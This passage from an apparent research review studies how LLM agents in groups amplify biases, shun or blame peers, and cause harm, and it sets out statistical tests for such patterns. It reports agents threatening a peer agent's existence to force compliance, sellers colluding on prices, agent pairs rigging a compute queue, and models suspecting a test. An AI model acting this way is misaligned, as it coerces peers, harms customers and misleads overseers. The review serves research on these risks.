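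The agents were therefore unbiased only while their memories were empty. The model already treated the two letters differently after certain histories, and playing in a group produced those histories. An experimenter could have found the same asymmetry in a single agent by writing the right history for it, much as Chen's scripted histories revealed favoritism that GPT-6 Astra had not shown in live play.

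A group's bias also affected how hard its choice was to reverse. Once a group had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other. The share of such agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. More were needed when the group had settled on the letter that groups tended to favor. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B agents that started with the less favored letter abandoned it without any added agents.

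### Why a larger group can be more one-sided

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 in the game, using eleven pairs of mostly socially sensitive words and many group sizes. To simulate thousands of agents without querying the models for every choice, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible memories, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Games played directly by the models gave closely matching results.

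Interaction changed the models' biases in three ways:

| Effect of interaction | Example with 24 agents |
|---|---|
| Amplified a bias | Llama agents leaned toward "Mexican" over "American", and groups settled on it even more often |
| Created a bias | GPT-4o agents had no clear preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" more often |
| Reversed a bias | Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups settled on "gay" |

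As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable. GPT-4o groups settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. The Llama reversal appeared only in groups of six or more. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall" to around 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White".

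Group size matters for roughly the same reason that the number of tosses matters with a slightly unfair coin. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time, heads will outnumber tails about 53% of the time in 11 tosses, but about 98% of the time in 10,001 tosses. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to settle on either word. In a large group, such accidents tend to cancel out, so a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result.

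Tests of single agents would have missed much of this. For the pair "her"/"his", the four models had nearly identical individual tendencies, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Large Llama groups often failed to settle on a word for two of the eleven pairs, "old"/"young" and "less"/"more".

### From words to victims

Both naming-game studies are about conventions, so applying them to targeting is an inference. The agents in those studies earned points for matching, whereas an agent on an ordinary team gains nothing by accusing the same peer as everyone else. Choosing a letter also harms nobody, and no evidence could show that one letter is right, but an accused agent can defend itself and its peers can check its work.

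The naming game is most similar to games where agents vote someone out, because a vote there only counts if others make the same choice. In these games, a large group might turn a slight, arbitrary preference, such as GPT-3.5's preference for certain letters in members' names, into the same choice of victim in nearly every run. To test this, an experimenter could replace the words in the naming game with the names of two group members, reward agents for agreeing on whom to remove, and vary the size of the group. Swapping the two members' names would show whether the choice of victim depended on the names.

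Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied 15 risks in simulated workflows, a setting closer to ordinary work, in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (published at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*). In some of these workflows, agents discussed a question over several rounds while a moderator synthesized the discussion. The group's decision drifted toward the majority view even when the moderator had initially opposed it and an expert minority disagreed.

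One agent's status could have a similar effect. When the setup marked an agent as an authority, agents later in the process followed its position and dropped plans that complied with the relevant standards. The accusation example above gives every accusation the same weight, which may be wrong for a group where one member has more standing, as DeepSeek may have had in the AI Village. To measure how much status matters, an experimenter could have a leader and an ordinary member make the same accusation in otherwise identical runs.

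Huang and colleagues also found that agents can exclude others without any accusation. Several agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay to change their place in the queue. Two agents could come to speed up each other's jobs and delay everyone else's without being told to cooperate. Telling agents to behave fairly often did not prevent this. The pair may have had nothing against the agents they delayed. If they only wanted cheap computing, making it plentiful should end the arrangement, but if they favored each other for some other reason, it might continue.

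### Roles that invite hostility

An agent's role can suggest how to treat a peer before the two have exchanged any messages. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, borrowed the roles of the Stanford prison experiment, a controversial 1971 study in which students played guards and prisoners. One agent played a guard told to keep order, and the other played a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and automated classifiers scored each message for toxicity, harassment and violence. The final version of the study covers 2,400 conversations with six models, according to FBK Magazine's *I Want to Break Free!* (2026).

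Two of the models, Mixtral and Mistral2, mixed up the roles or otherwise failed in most conversations, so the researchers dropped them. With the other four, hostile messages appeared even when the prompt gave neither agent a personality. Guards were generally more toxic than prisoners. The prisoner's goal strongly affected whether the prisoner achieved it but had almost no effect on the level of hostility.

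In the 2024 analysis, the share of toxic messages was about 38 percentage points higher with an abusive guard than with a respectful one. FBK Magazine compares each with a guard that had no set personality, and reports that the abusive guard increased toxicity by 25% and the respectful one decreased it by 12%. Those two figures are unreliable because guards without a personality only faced prisoners without one, so the comparison can't separate the guard's effect from the prisoner's. The comparison between abusive and respectful guards doesn't have this problem.

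Escalation seems to explain little of the hostility. One agent's hostility generally did not predict the other's in the next message, and hostility usually stayed level or peaked early. Campedelli and colleagues therefore attribute it mainly to the guard's personality and the roles. But each agent sent only about ten messages, so their test could easily have missed a moderate tendency to retaliate. They also never paired agents of equal rank, so some of the hostility could have come from the prison setting rather than the hierarchy.

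Brazilek, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) did vary rank in *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management*. Each of six models needed an agent called Atlas to complete a simple office task, such as tidying a file, but Atlas politely refused every time. The model could keep asking or report the outcome. It also rated the pressure in each of its own messages on a nine-step scale, with threats to Atlas's standing or existence at the top.

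Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro made such threats in 89 of 120 conversations when they were coordinators with no authority over Atlas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did so in at most one of 60. In another version, the researchers hid the scale and had a separate model score the messages. Giving the first four models the title of manager in this version raised the number of conversations with threats from 109 to 166 out of 240. Authority increased the hostility, but the difference between models was larger. No model made threats when explicitly instructed not to coerce.

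The scenario encouraged threats to some degree. Atlas already faced decommissioning if it did not deliver, so a model that threatened it with shutdown was partly restating the situation. No model had to carry out a threat, either. The manager version may also have looked more artificial than the coordinator version, since DeepSeek mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a coordinator.

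Both experiments involve two agents, so neither shows a group converging on one member. In a larger team, assigning one agent a role below all the others could cause this, because each of the others would have the same reason to pressure it. If the experimenter then gave the subordinate role to a different agent, the others should pressure that agent instead.

### Habits learned from human text

Training on human writing probably underlies several of the other mechanisms. That writing includes many stories in which guards bully prisoners and crowds join in an attack. Training on it could help explain why models follow majorities, why models from different companies share some biases, and why models turn hostile in certain roles.

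Some evidence suggests that these biases come from the original training text. Ashery and colleagues found the same collective biases in models that had not gone through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Their result doesn't identify which part of the text is responsible. Flint and colleagues also consider that text a likely source of the individual biases, but they could not separate its influence from that of later training or the prompt.

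Human text can't be the whole explanation, since models from different developers are trained on much of the same material and still behave differently. Qwen and GPT-4o groups settled on opposite pronouns, and the Claude models rarely threatened Atlas. Later training may suppress a tendency in one model and leave it in another.

To test how much the familiar prison story contributes to the hostility, an experimenter could repeat the prison experiment with the same unequal powers and conflicting goals, but without the words "guard", "prisoner" and "escape". One agent, called a Kappa, would control a schedule, and the other, called a Tilon, would ask for changes to it. If the hostility disappeared, the models had probably been following the prison story; otherwise, unequal power would be the better explanation.

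## How can exclusion be told apart from chance, fair criticism or an artifact?

An observer has to establish that a pattern exists before looking for its cause. A member may receive 40% of its group's criticism by chance, or because it made 40% of the errors. The software or the prompt may also make any agent in that member's position a target. An observer can distinguish many of these cases with a good log and repeated runs.

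### What to record

The log should record the sender, recipient, type, time and outcome of each act. The sender shows whether 24 criticisms came from five agents or mostly from one. The recipient is essential because a bias may appear only in which acts go to which peers, as it did among Lee's agents. The time shows which earlier accusations the sender could have read, and a saved copy of the sender's full prompt shows which ones it was given.

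A record of an exclusion should include who or what caused it. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played 20 rounds of a game in which groups of four paid into a shared pot. In some conditions, the agents rated their groupmates after each round, and the software converted the ratings into tie strengths, weighting negative ratings four times as heavily as positive ones. It then excluded any agent whose average tie strength fell below a threshold, which happened to fewer than 1% of agents. In a log that recorded only the exclusions, the group would appear to have expelled these agents, although no agent had decided to.

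Researchers also have to decide which messages count as criticism. Two members of Muralidharan's team independently coded 52 messages from their agents' discussions as proposals, agreements and so on. The coders' agreement with each other was 0.898, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then coded the rest and scored 0.842 against the human labels. A coder looking for criticism should not see the agents' names or models, because a coder that shares the group's bias might count a neutral remark to an unpopular member as an attack.

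### Five measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Share of criticism | Criticisms the member received ÷ all criticisms in the group |
| Concentration | Sum of the squared shares of all members |
| Assortativity | (share of ties within groups − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance) |
| Unanswered messages | The member's messages that got no reply ÷ its messages that reached a recipient's prompt |
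| Lost access | Turns in which the member lacked a tool, channel or resource that its role normally has ÷ all its turns |

Assortativity measures how far a network divides along group lines. Lee drew a tie between two agents when their average trust in each other was at least 0.6. If 70% of ties fall within groups and chance would put 50% there, assortativity is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. The usual formula gives too low a value in small groups because it counts links from agents to themselves as possible. With six agents in two groups of three, each agent has two possible partners inside its group and three outside, so random ties fall within groups only 40% of the time. The formula uses 50% as the chance level, so assortativity comes out at about −0.2 when the agents have no preference.

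Lee also measured favoritism per act, as the average change in trust from acts toward groupmates minus the average change from acts toward outsiders. The difference ranged from 0.011 in OLMo to 0.054 in Qwen3 when labels were visible, and was close to zero when they were hidden. This measure is easier to compare across experiments than accumulated trust, which depends on how long a run lasts.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* applies a similar measure to votes. It calculates how often the recipient of a message adopts the sender's vote in the next round, then divides the average for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels. In the exclusion game with twelve agents in equal groups, the ratio was 2.98 when the agents saw each other's true model families. Pairs that never exchanged a message count as zero, so the ratio can rise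 either because agents persuade agents with their own label more easily or because they write to them more often.

### Is 24 out of 60 too many?

Suppose six agents each send ten criticisms, and one agent receives 24. Those 24 must come from the 50 criticisms sent by the other five agents, each of whom has five peers to choose from. If they chose at random, the agent would receive an average of 50 × 1/5 = 10 criticisms, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. A count of 24 is about five standard deviations above that average. Independent random choices would produce a count that high for a given agent in about one in 120,000 groups.

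The shares give the same impression. If the other five members split the remaining 36 criticisms evenly, concentration is 0.4² + 5 × 0.12² = 0.232, and the effective number of targets is 1/0.232, or about 4.3. Random choice would give about 5.6 rather than six, because chance makes the counts unequal.

Two problems make this evidence look stronger than it is. One is that the observer probably chose the member after seeing the counts. With six members, an extreme count is up to six times as likely to occur for at least one of them as for a member named in advance. This makes little difference to a count of 24, but the chance of a count of at least 16 rises from 3% for a member named in advance to about 18% for any of the six.

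The larger problem is that messages influence each other. An agent that has criticized a peer once may return to the same complaint. In the extreme case, each agent picks one target at random and sends it all ten criticisms. The group has then made six choices, not 60:

| How agents choose | Chance that a member named in advance gets at least 24 | Chance that some member does |
|---|---|---|
| Independently for every message | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
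| Once, then repeat ten times | 5.8% | 34% |

A third of such groups would therefore contain a member with at least 24 criticisms, even though no agent had a reason to prefer any target. Copying between agents has a similar effect. The count doesn't show that anything about the member attracted the criticism, though receiving it may still affect what the member does next.

### Shuffling names across whole runs

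A permutation test avoids having to model how the messages influence each other. Suppose an experimenter suspects that agents named A5 attract criticism, and runs the group ten times with the names assigned at random each time. The test has three steps:

1. Calculate A5's average share of criticism over the ten runs.
2. Within each run, shuffle the names among the six agents, leave every message where it is, and recalculate the average.
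3. Repeat the shuffle many times and count how often the shuffled average is at least as high as the real one.

*p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles)*

*Prompted Identity* tests its ratio with this formula, shuffling the labels 1,000 times in each run. Adding 1 counts the real arrangement among the possible ones, so *p* can never be zero. Shuffling the labels leaves repeated and copied messages unchanged, so they can't make the real result look exceptional.

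Under this test, a single run also provides only weak evidence. The name A5 can be assigned to only six agents, so the lowest possible *p* from one run is 1/6, however lopsided the criticism is. If A5 receives the most criticism in all three of three runs, *p* is 1/216. If the experimenter picked A5 only after seeing those runs, *p* rises to 1/36, because any of the six names could have shown the same pattern. Using some runs to identify a possible target and new runs to test it is cleaner.

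Ecologists have used such tests for years on animal networks, and their disputes about the method also apply to agents. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, warn that the tests often give false positives and false negatives when the shuffle doesn't match the hypothesis. Shuffling messages among recipients tests whether each message had a random target. If six agents each repeated one complaint to one recipient, the test would reject randomness even if the group had no bias toward a particular member.

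Shuffling names has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that nothing else about the setup is tied to the name. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia games, groups that took turns to speak voted out the first speaker unusually often. If A1 had always spoken first, the effect of speaking first would have looked like an effect of its name. The best protection is to randomize the speaking order when running the experiment. *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis* describes another protection, restricting which names can be swapped. For example, if coordinators get more criticism than other agents, the analyst can shuffle names only among agents with the same role.

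Small groups also limit tests of group labels. *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* illustrates shuffling labels with three males and three females. Six agents split evenly between two labels likewise allow only 20 arrangements, so a single run can't produce a *p* below 5%.

The number of runs needed depends on the pattern. Alisch and colleagues found more recurring pairs than expected in ten runs of their main setup, but not when they analyzed only five of those runs. Their failure to find recurring pairs with other sets of personalities is therefore weak evidence that there are none, since they ran each set only five times. The negative result for Llama 4 Scout is stronger. In ten runs, 11 pairs formed a lasting bond in at least three runs, compared with about 21 expected from random pairing.

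### Dividing by conduct

Even a pattern that survives these tests may be fair. The simplest check is to divide the criticism by the number of errors. Suppose the group made 20 errors in all:

| Errors by the member | Its criticisms per error | The others' criticisms per error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 ÷ 8 = 3 | 36 ÷ 12 = 3 |
| 4 | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 | 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 |

When the member made eight errors, it was criticized at the same rate as everyone else. When it made four, each error drew almost three times as much criticism, which fits asymmetric blame.

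The second result could still reflect fair criticism, because errors differ in how much harm they do and how easy they are to see. If one of the four errors deleted everyone's work, it could deserve most of the 24 criticisms. An experimenter can remove this doubt by planting the same error in different agents' work in different runs, as Arslan did with faults in a supply chain.

Dividing criticism by errors can also hide earlier unfairness. A member that peers have stopped answering lacks information and will probably make more mistakes. The criticism of those mistakes may be accurate, but the group helped cause them. This is one reason to record when messages went unanswered and when errors occurred. If the unanswered messages came first, an equal rate of criticism per error doesn't show that the group treated the member fairly.

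An agent's own conduct explains some of the bad treatment that researchers have measured. In Muralidharan and colleagues' game, agents that contributed less than their groupmates got worse ratings, which weakened their ties. Agents that had contributed too little raised their next contribution only slightly in response to ratings, but much more when the group also talked before contributing. Exclusion was also slightly less common with discussion.

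### Finding the cause, one change at a time

If criticism of a member is neither chance nor a fair response to its conduct, the next step is to find out what attracts it. The experimenter reruns the group with one change at a time:

| Change | What it means if the pattern disappears or moves |
|---|---|
| 1. Hide group labels | Agents were using the labels |
| 2. Give every agent a new name | The name attracted criticism, or agents were looking it up in their records |
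| 3. Shuffle speaking order and position in the workflow | Any agent in that position would have been a target |
| 4. Put a different model behind the targeted role | The model's conduct or style was responsible, not the role |
| 5. Hide earlier accusations | Agents were copying each other |
| 6. Reset memory | Records of earlier rounds kept the pattern going |
| 7. Reword the prompt | The pattern depended on the wording |

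The first two changes work best together, because agents that can't see labels may still recognize a peer by its name, as Chen's test with new names showed. The experimenter should also try each change in several runs, since the target may shift by chance.

Changing the model behind a role can show whether peers respond to what an agent is or to what they believe it is. In *Prompted Identity*, agents formed blocs around the model families announced in the prompt, even when those labels were false. To check whether agents might recognize related models by their writing, the researchers measured how predictable each agent's messages were to the other models. Messages were only slightly more predictable to models from the same family, and this similarity followed the true family, whereas the blocs followed the announced one.

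Even after a careful swap of family labels, the false labels can still partly match the real families. In one setup, nine agents came from three families of four, three and two members. The researchers gave every agent a false family label while keeping the number of each label the same. Any such assignment gives all members of at least one real family the same false label. Agents that grouped by label therefore also seemed, to some extent, to group by real family.

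Memory needs its own control because it can carry one agent's behavior over to another. Alisch and colleagues took an agent with an authoritarian personality and swapped either its instructions or its memory with those of 20 other agents. On personality tests, each kind of swap moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the agent whose instructions or memory it received. Every swap involved the same authoritarian agent, so this figure may not apply to others. In a running simulation, an agent that would otherwise have taken 49 actions in a day took none after receiving the memory and conversation history of an agent that had gone silent. An experimenter who replaces the model behind a targeted role but keeps the role's memory file has therefore changed only part of the agent.

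An apparent effect can depend on the prompt's wording. In gpt-4.1-mini, Chen's history effect vanished when the prompt was written in plain prose. Changing the task can also help test an explanation. In *Prompted Identity*, agents formed blocs in an exclusion game and, more weakly, when the same kinds of agents had to elect a leader and nobody could be removed. Self-protection therefore can't fully explain the blocs, though it might explain why they were stronger in the exclusion game.

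If none of the changes has an effect, two causes may each be enough to sustain the pattern. For example, copying and a shared bias can each produce a unanimous accusation, so agents who can't see earlier accusations may still agree because of the shared bias. The experimenter would then have to remove both causes at once. A small sample can also hide a real effect, so Chen claims that a change made no difference only when the data can rule out an effect larger than one point out of ten.

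Running many tests makes false positives likely. If seven changes are each tried on six models, about two of the 42 comparisons should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Chen corrected for this across 1,115 tests. After a similar correction, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that only two of six pairs of models differed significantly in how strongly their agents linked to peers with the same attributes.

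Asking agents about their views can change what they do. Muralidharan and colleagues privately asked agents what others typically paid and what they ought to pay, then showed the answers in later prompts. Payments rose in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of ten. Asking agents whom they distrust could likewise make them more suspicious. Alisch and colleagues avoided this problem by copying each agent at set times and questioning only the copy.

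### Do simulated societies show anything real?

Some critics doubt that these experiments reveal social behavior at all. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in its revised version of September 2026, audits 576 simulation studies from 350 papers against six principles:

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
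| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data from real people | 36.1% |

The audit found that 91.1% broke at least one principle and only 2.4% clearly met all six. The 90% figure that Chen cites comes from an earlier pilot, in which 35 of 39 papers broke at least one.

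To test unawareness, the auditors showed six recent models the instructions from each study and asked what the study was investigating. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases, up from 50.8% for the older models in the pilot. Studies using hidden-role games such as Mafia did especially badly, with only 6.7% meeting the unawareness principle. This is unsurprising, since a prompt can hardly explain the rules of such a game without revealing which game it is.

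The figure for minimal control is less certain. The same six models judged whether each prompt steered agents toward the result, and they disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 28% of the prompts acceptable, while Gemini 3.7 Flash rated 73% acceptable. The models' agreement with human judges was moderate on average.

The audit also repeated five published experiments with the principles enforced, including two discussed above. Under the original design of Cisneros-Velarde's work on friends and enemies, groups of three reached a balanced pattern in 60.7% of runs. The figure fell to 34.4% when agents had to work out relationships from conversation, with no hint of the theory. Agents often stayed friends with two peers who were enemies of each other. The original design may therefore exaggerate how readily agents unite against a shared enemy.

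The other experiment held up better. In De Marzo and colleagues' network, newcomers saw how many links each member had. In the new version, they talked to potential friends and saw no numbers, but some members still became far more popular than others. The new network had only 300 agents, down from 2,500, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. According to the audit's summary, reported effects "often vanish or reverse". A fairer summary of these five cases is that four weakened and one survived.

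The principles apply to studies that use agents to learn about people. They explicitly leave out research on how a group of machines behaves in its own right, which includes much of the work on exclusion among agents. A company that runs fifty copies of one model has no reason to give them different life stories, and data on humans can't show whether those copies shut each other out. Unawareness and minimal control still matter. If agents exclude a peer only because they recognize a famous experiment, or because the prompt invites them to, they may not do so in ordinary work.

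### Are agents repeating what they have read?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise the strongest form of the recognition problem. They question results from the naming game, in which whole groups of agents settled on one letter. They asked 14 models, ten times each, what the game's instructions reminded them of. Most recognized a coordination game and identified the best move after a match as repeating it. Fewer could predict how a whole group would end up. They argue that the agents may just be reproducing results from papers in their training data. Disguising the letters wouldn't help, because a model can recognize the structure of the game.

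They also object that the simulation's code removes an agent's other options from its list after a match, which makes further matches more likely. If so, the agreement is partly caused by the software.

*Reply* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), from the original team, describes the rule about matches as a standard part of the game. It points out that the rule treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why groups favored one. It also reports that several models were asked whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Agents that followed the textbook advice and stuck to their first successful letter would prevent a large group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. Textbook knowledge also wouldn't explain why the favored letter depended on the model, or why some Llama groups abandoned a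 letter they had already agreed on.

The reply is convincing about which letter wins, because the agents could not have learned to prefer M from any paper in their training data. But they could easily have learned from such papers to repeat a successful choice, so the reply is weaker on that habit. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that this concern about training data may rule out some experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer. When they informally asked models about the game in 2024, most said they had based their choices on the published literature.

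Chen's reversed script is the best evidence that agents don't show favoritism only because they recognize a textbook experiment. After reading it, agents favored the other group, contrary to the textbook result. They may simply have been continuing the pattern in the prompt, but that habit wouldn't depend on recognizing an experiment, so it could also affect agents in real use.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that behavior alone can't identify a social norm, because agents may act alike out of shared expectations, self-interest or imitation. They recommend that researchers switch off each possible mechanism separately and measure what agents expect of each other. To apply this to a vote to remove a member, researchers could privately ask copies of the agents whom they expect the others to accuse and who they think deserves to be accused. If most agents expected an accusation that few thought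 was deserved, the vote would probably reflect conformity more than a shared judgment.

### Which findings survive these objections?

The controlled studies answer different objections, and none answers all of them:

| Study | What it controls for | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Lee | Hidden labels, random partners, 20 runs per condition | Whether models recognized the experiment |
| Chen | Reversed histories, new names, four wordings | Few societies per condition, mostly one company's models |
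| *Prompted Identity* | False and arbitrary labels, several tasks, 50 runs | Whom the groups removed |
| Huang and Xiao | Random starting seat, visible against simultaneous statements | Whether results extend beyond a familiar game and one main model |
| Rehm | Ballots that differ in one respect | Whom agents would choose to remove |
| Arslan | Planted faults, matched runs without them | Why agents blame the first step |
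| Anthropic | An ordinary programming task, 120 runs per model | Whom an agent would single out if given a choice |

The evidence is strongest for the claim that visible labels make agents treat peers differently. Lee, Chen and *Prompted Identity* used different tasks and models, and in each case the effect depended on information that the experimenter could remove or swap. The evidence that position attracts blame or votes is also good, because Arslan and Huang and Xiao knew who was guilty and varied position independently of guilt. There is much less evidence that agents, left to themselves, would choose to exclude an innocent peer.

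The AI Village and the simulated towns can't fill this gap, because the Village's game and the towns' prompts encouraged suspicion or hostility. Each dramatic event also comes from a single run that nobody repeated.

Researchers could test such events by replaying them from saved states. Alisch and colleagues restarted a world from a saved point after altering two of its agents. With similar records from the Village, researchers could replay the day many times from the morning before the vote against GPT-5, giving the badly indented script to a different agent in half the replays. If the group then voted out whichever agent had the script, the script had raised the suspicion. If it kept voting out GPT-5, the more likely cause would be GPT-5's silence the day before or what the other agents already believed about it.

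## What harm could these patterns do in large deployments?

A biased choice of peer does harm if the chosen agent is worse, or if the agent passed over represents a person, knows something the group needs, or gets a bad reputation that others act on. None of the experiments above traced exclusion through to actual harm in a large deployment, so most of these routes to harm rest on separate pieces of evidence. In the table, "shown" means that the harm happened to real people or on live systems.

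| Route to harm | Status |
|---|---|
| Work goes to a worse agent | Shown only in simulation |
| People get worse terms because other agents shun theirs | Inferred |
| A group overlooks the facts that should decide its choice | Shown only in simulation |
| An agent pressures or attacks a person who stands in its way | Shown |
| Agents reuse accounts and instructions that earlier agents left behind | Shown |
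| Another system accepts a false accusation against an agent | Shown only in simulation |

### Work that goes to the wrong agent

According to *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), agent marketplaces and the software that coordinates teams of agents are beginning to let agents choose which others to work with. An agent can choose badly even when there are no group labels. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought from agents representing restaurants or building contractors. The assistants accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and hardly ever accepted the third. The paper reports that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but its figures for GPT-4.1 choosing contractors (60% against 13.3%) show only a 4.5-fold advantage.

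Taking the first of several equally good offers does not harm the customer. But when assistants saw 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 4.3% for GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a few businesses regardless of how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that poorly matched businesses often sent their proposals early and that the assistants accepted them. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare more offers.

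A coordinator can also pick badly because it relies on what agents report about themselves. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents, some of which exaggerated their quality, and had a router assign work to whichever reported the highest. The results were 19% worse than with random assignment (0.55 against 0.68), and about 4% worse in a check with real Claude models (8.90 against 9.30).

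A coordinator can exclude a good agent even if its records are accurate and it has no bias against that agent. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) uses a setup in which a coordinator sees how often two peers have answered correctly and picks one for the next question. Suppose peer A is right 70% of the time and peer B 90%, and the coordinator tries each once, then always picks the one with the better record. In 7% of runs (0.7 × 0.1), A answers its first question correctly and B answers its first incorrectly, so the coordinator never picks B again. It is then right 70% of the time instead of 90%.

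The paper compares models with UCB1, a standard rule that avoids this by adding a bonus for peers that the coordinator has rarely tried:

*score = success rate + c × √(log t / n)*

Here *t* is the number of questions so far, *n* is how many of them went to that peer, and *c* sets the size of the bonus. If A has answered six of nine questions correctly and B has failed its only one, then with a *c* of 1, A scores 1.17 and B scores 1.52, so B gets another chance. I infer that without such a rule, coordinators that share a record could all stop giving B work after one wrong answer.

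### Worse terms for the people behind the agents

When an agent trades for someone, that person loses out if other agents treat it badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and, in two of the runs, randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals.

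The employees hardly noticed the difference, rating the Opus deals 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. The employees lost nothing, because they exchanged goods only on the terms of a run in which everyone had Opus.

Haiku's users did worse because Haiku bargained less well, not because other agents avoided it. But exclusion could plausibly cost people money in a similar way. One Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing bidders pushed the price to $65. If most buyers' agents had ignored the listing, no one would have bid the price up, and the seller would have seen a lower price with no sign of the cause.

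A group of agents can also worsen the terms for everyone outside it. In a simulation by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale prices, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Real customers facing such sellers would pay more, even if no agent had anything against them.

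### Facts that never reach the decision

When a group excludes a member, it loses whatever only that member knows. Suppose four agents must choose between X and Y. All of them know the same three points in favor of X, and each also knows one point in favor of Y that the others don't. Each agent alone sees three points for X and one for Y, so it prefers X. Together they have four points for Y and three for X. If they ignore one member, they have three points for each option.

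In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind of problem. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The evidence all four had favored the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents should have led the group to the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

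If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, at least three would have picked the better option in 31% of episodes. Most models' groups therefore did about as badly as guessing or worse, although they had all the information they needed. In comparable experiments with people, some participants never mention what only they know, and others mention it but don't insist once a consensus has formed. The scores don't distinguish between these two failures in agents.

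The test shows how easily a group loses information even when no agent is excluded. To measure what exclusion adds, an experimenter could give the deciding fact either to an agent with the majority's group label or to one with a different label. An exchange in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* suggests that a shared label might lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. The agent had the right answer to a difficult science question but backed a peer with the wrong one because both belonged to the same model family. After two members of that family gave the wrong answer, the agent adopted it. The group elected the mistaken peer as leader with seven of nine votes and answered incorrectly. In another run, an agent backed a peer for its label but kept its own correct answer, so these excerpts don't show how often labels change answers.

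Agents can also trust a bad source too much. In a separate Anthropic test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it knew only through reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any of them might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. As this rate increased, routing accuracy fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5.

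One policy Anthropic used for comparison ignores the liar completely once two other scouts have contradicted it. Excluding the liar was correct in this test, and the weaker models didn't do it enough. Anthropic argues that making agents generally more trusting or more suspicious would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a more capable model can avoid both problems.

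### When humans are the out-group

Wang and colleagues found that agents stopped favoring their own group when the prompt described the other group as human. They then tried to restore the favoritism by tampering with the agents' beliefs. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table gives the average payoff-table column the agents chose, from 1 to 13, where 7 is roughly neutral and lower numbers mean favoring a groupmate over an outsider. The three kinds of payoff table differ in how much the outsider loses for each point the groupmate gains.

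| What agents learned about the other group | Outsider loses more | Equal | Outsider loses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
| Humans | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| "Humans", but the agent's profile denied it | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| "Humans", but notes in memory cast doubt on it | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
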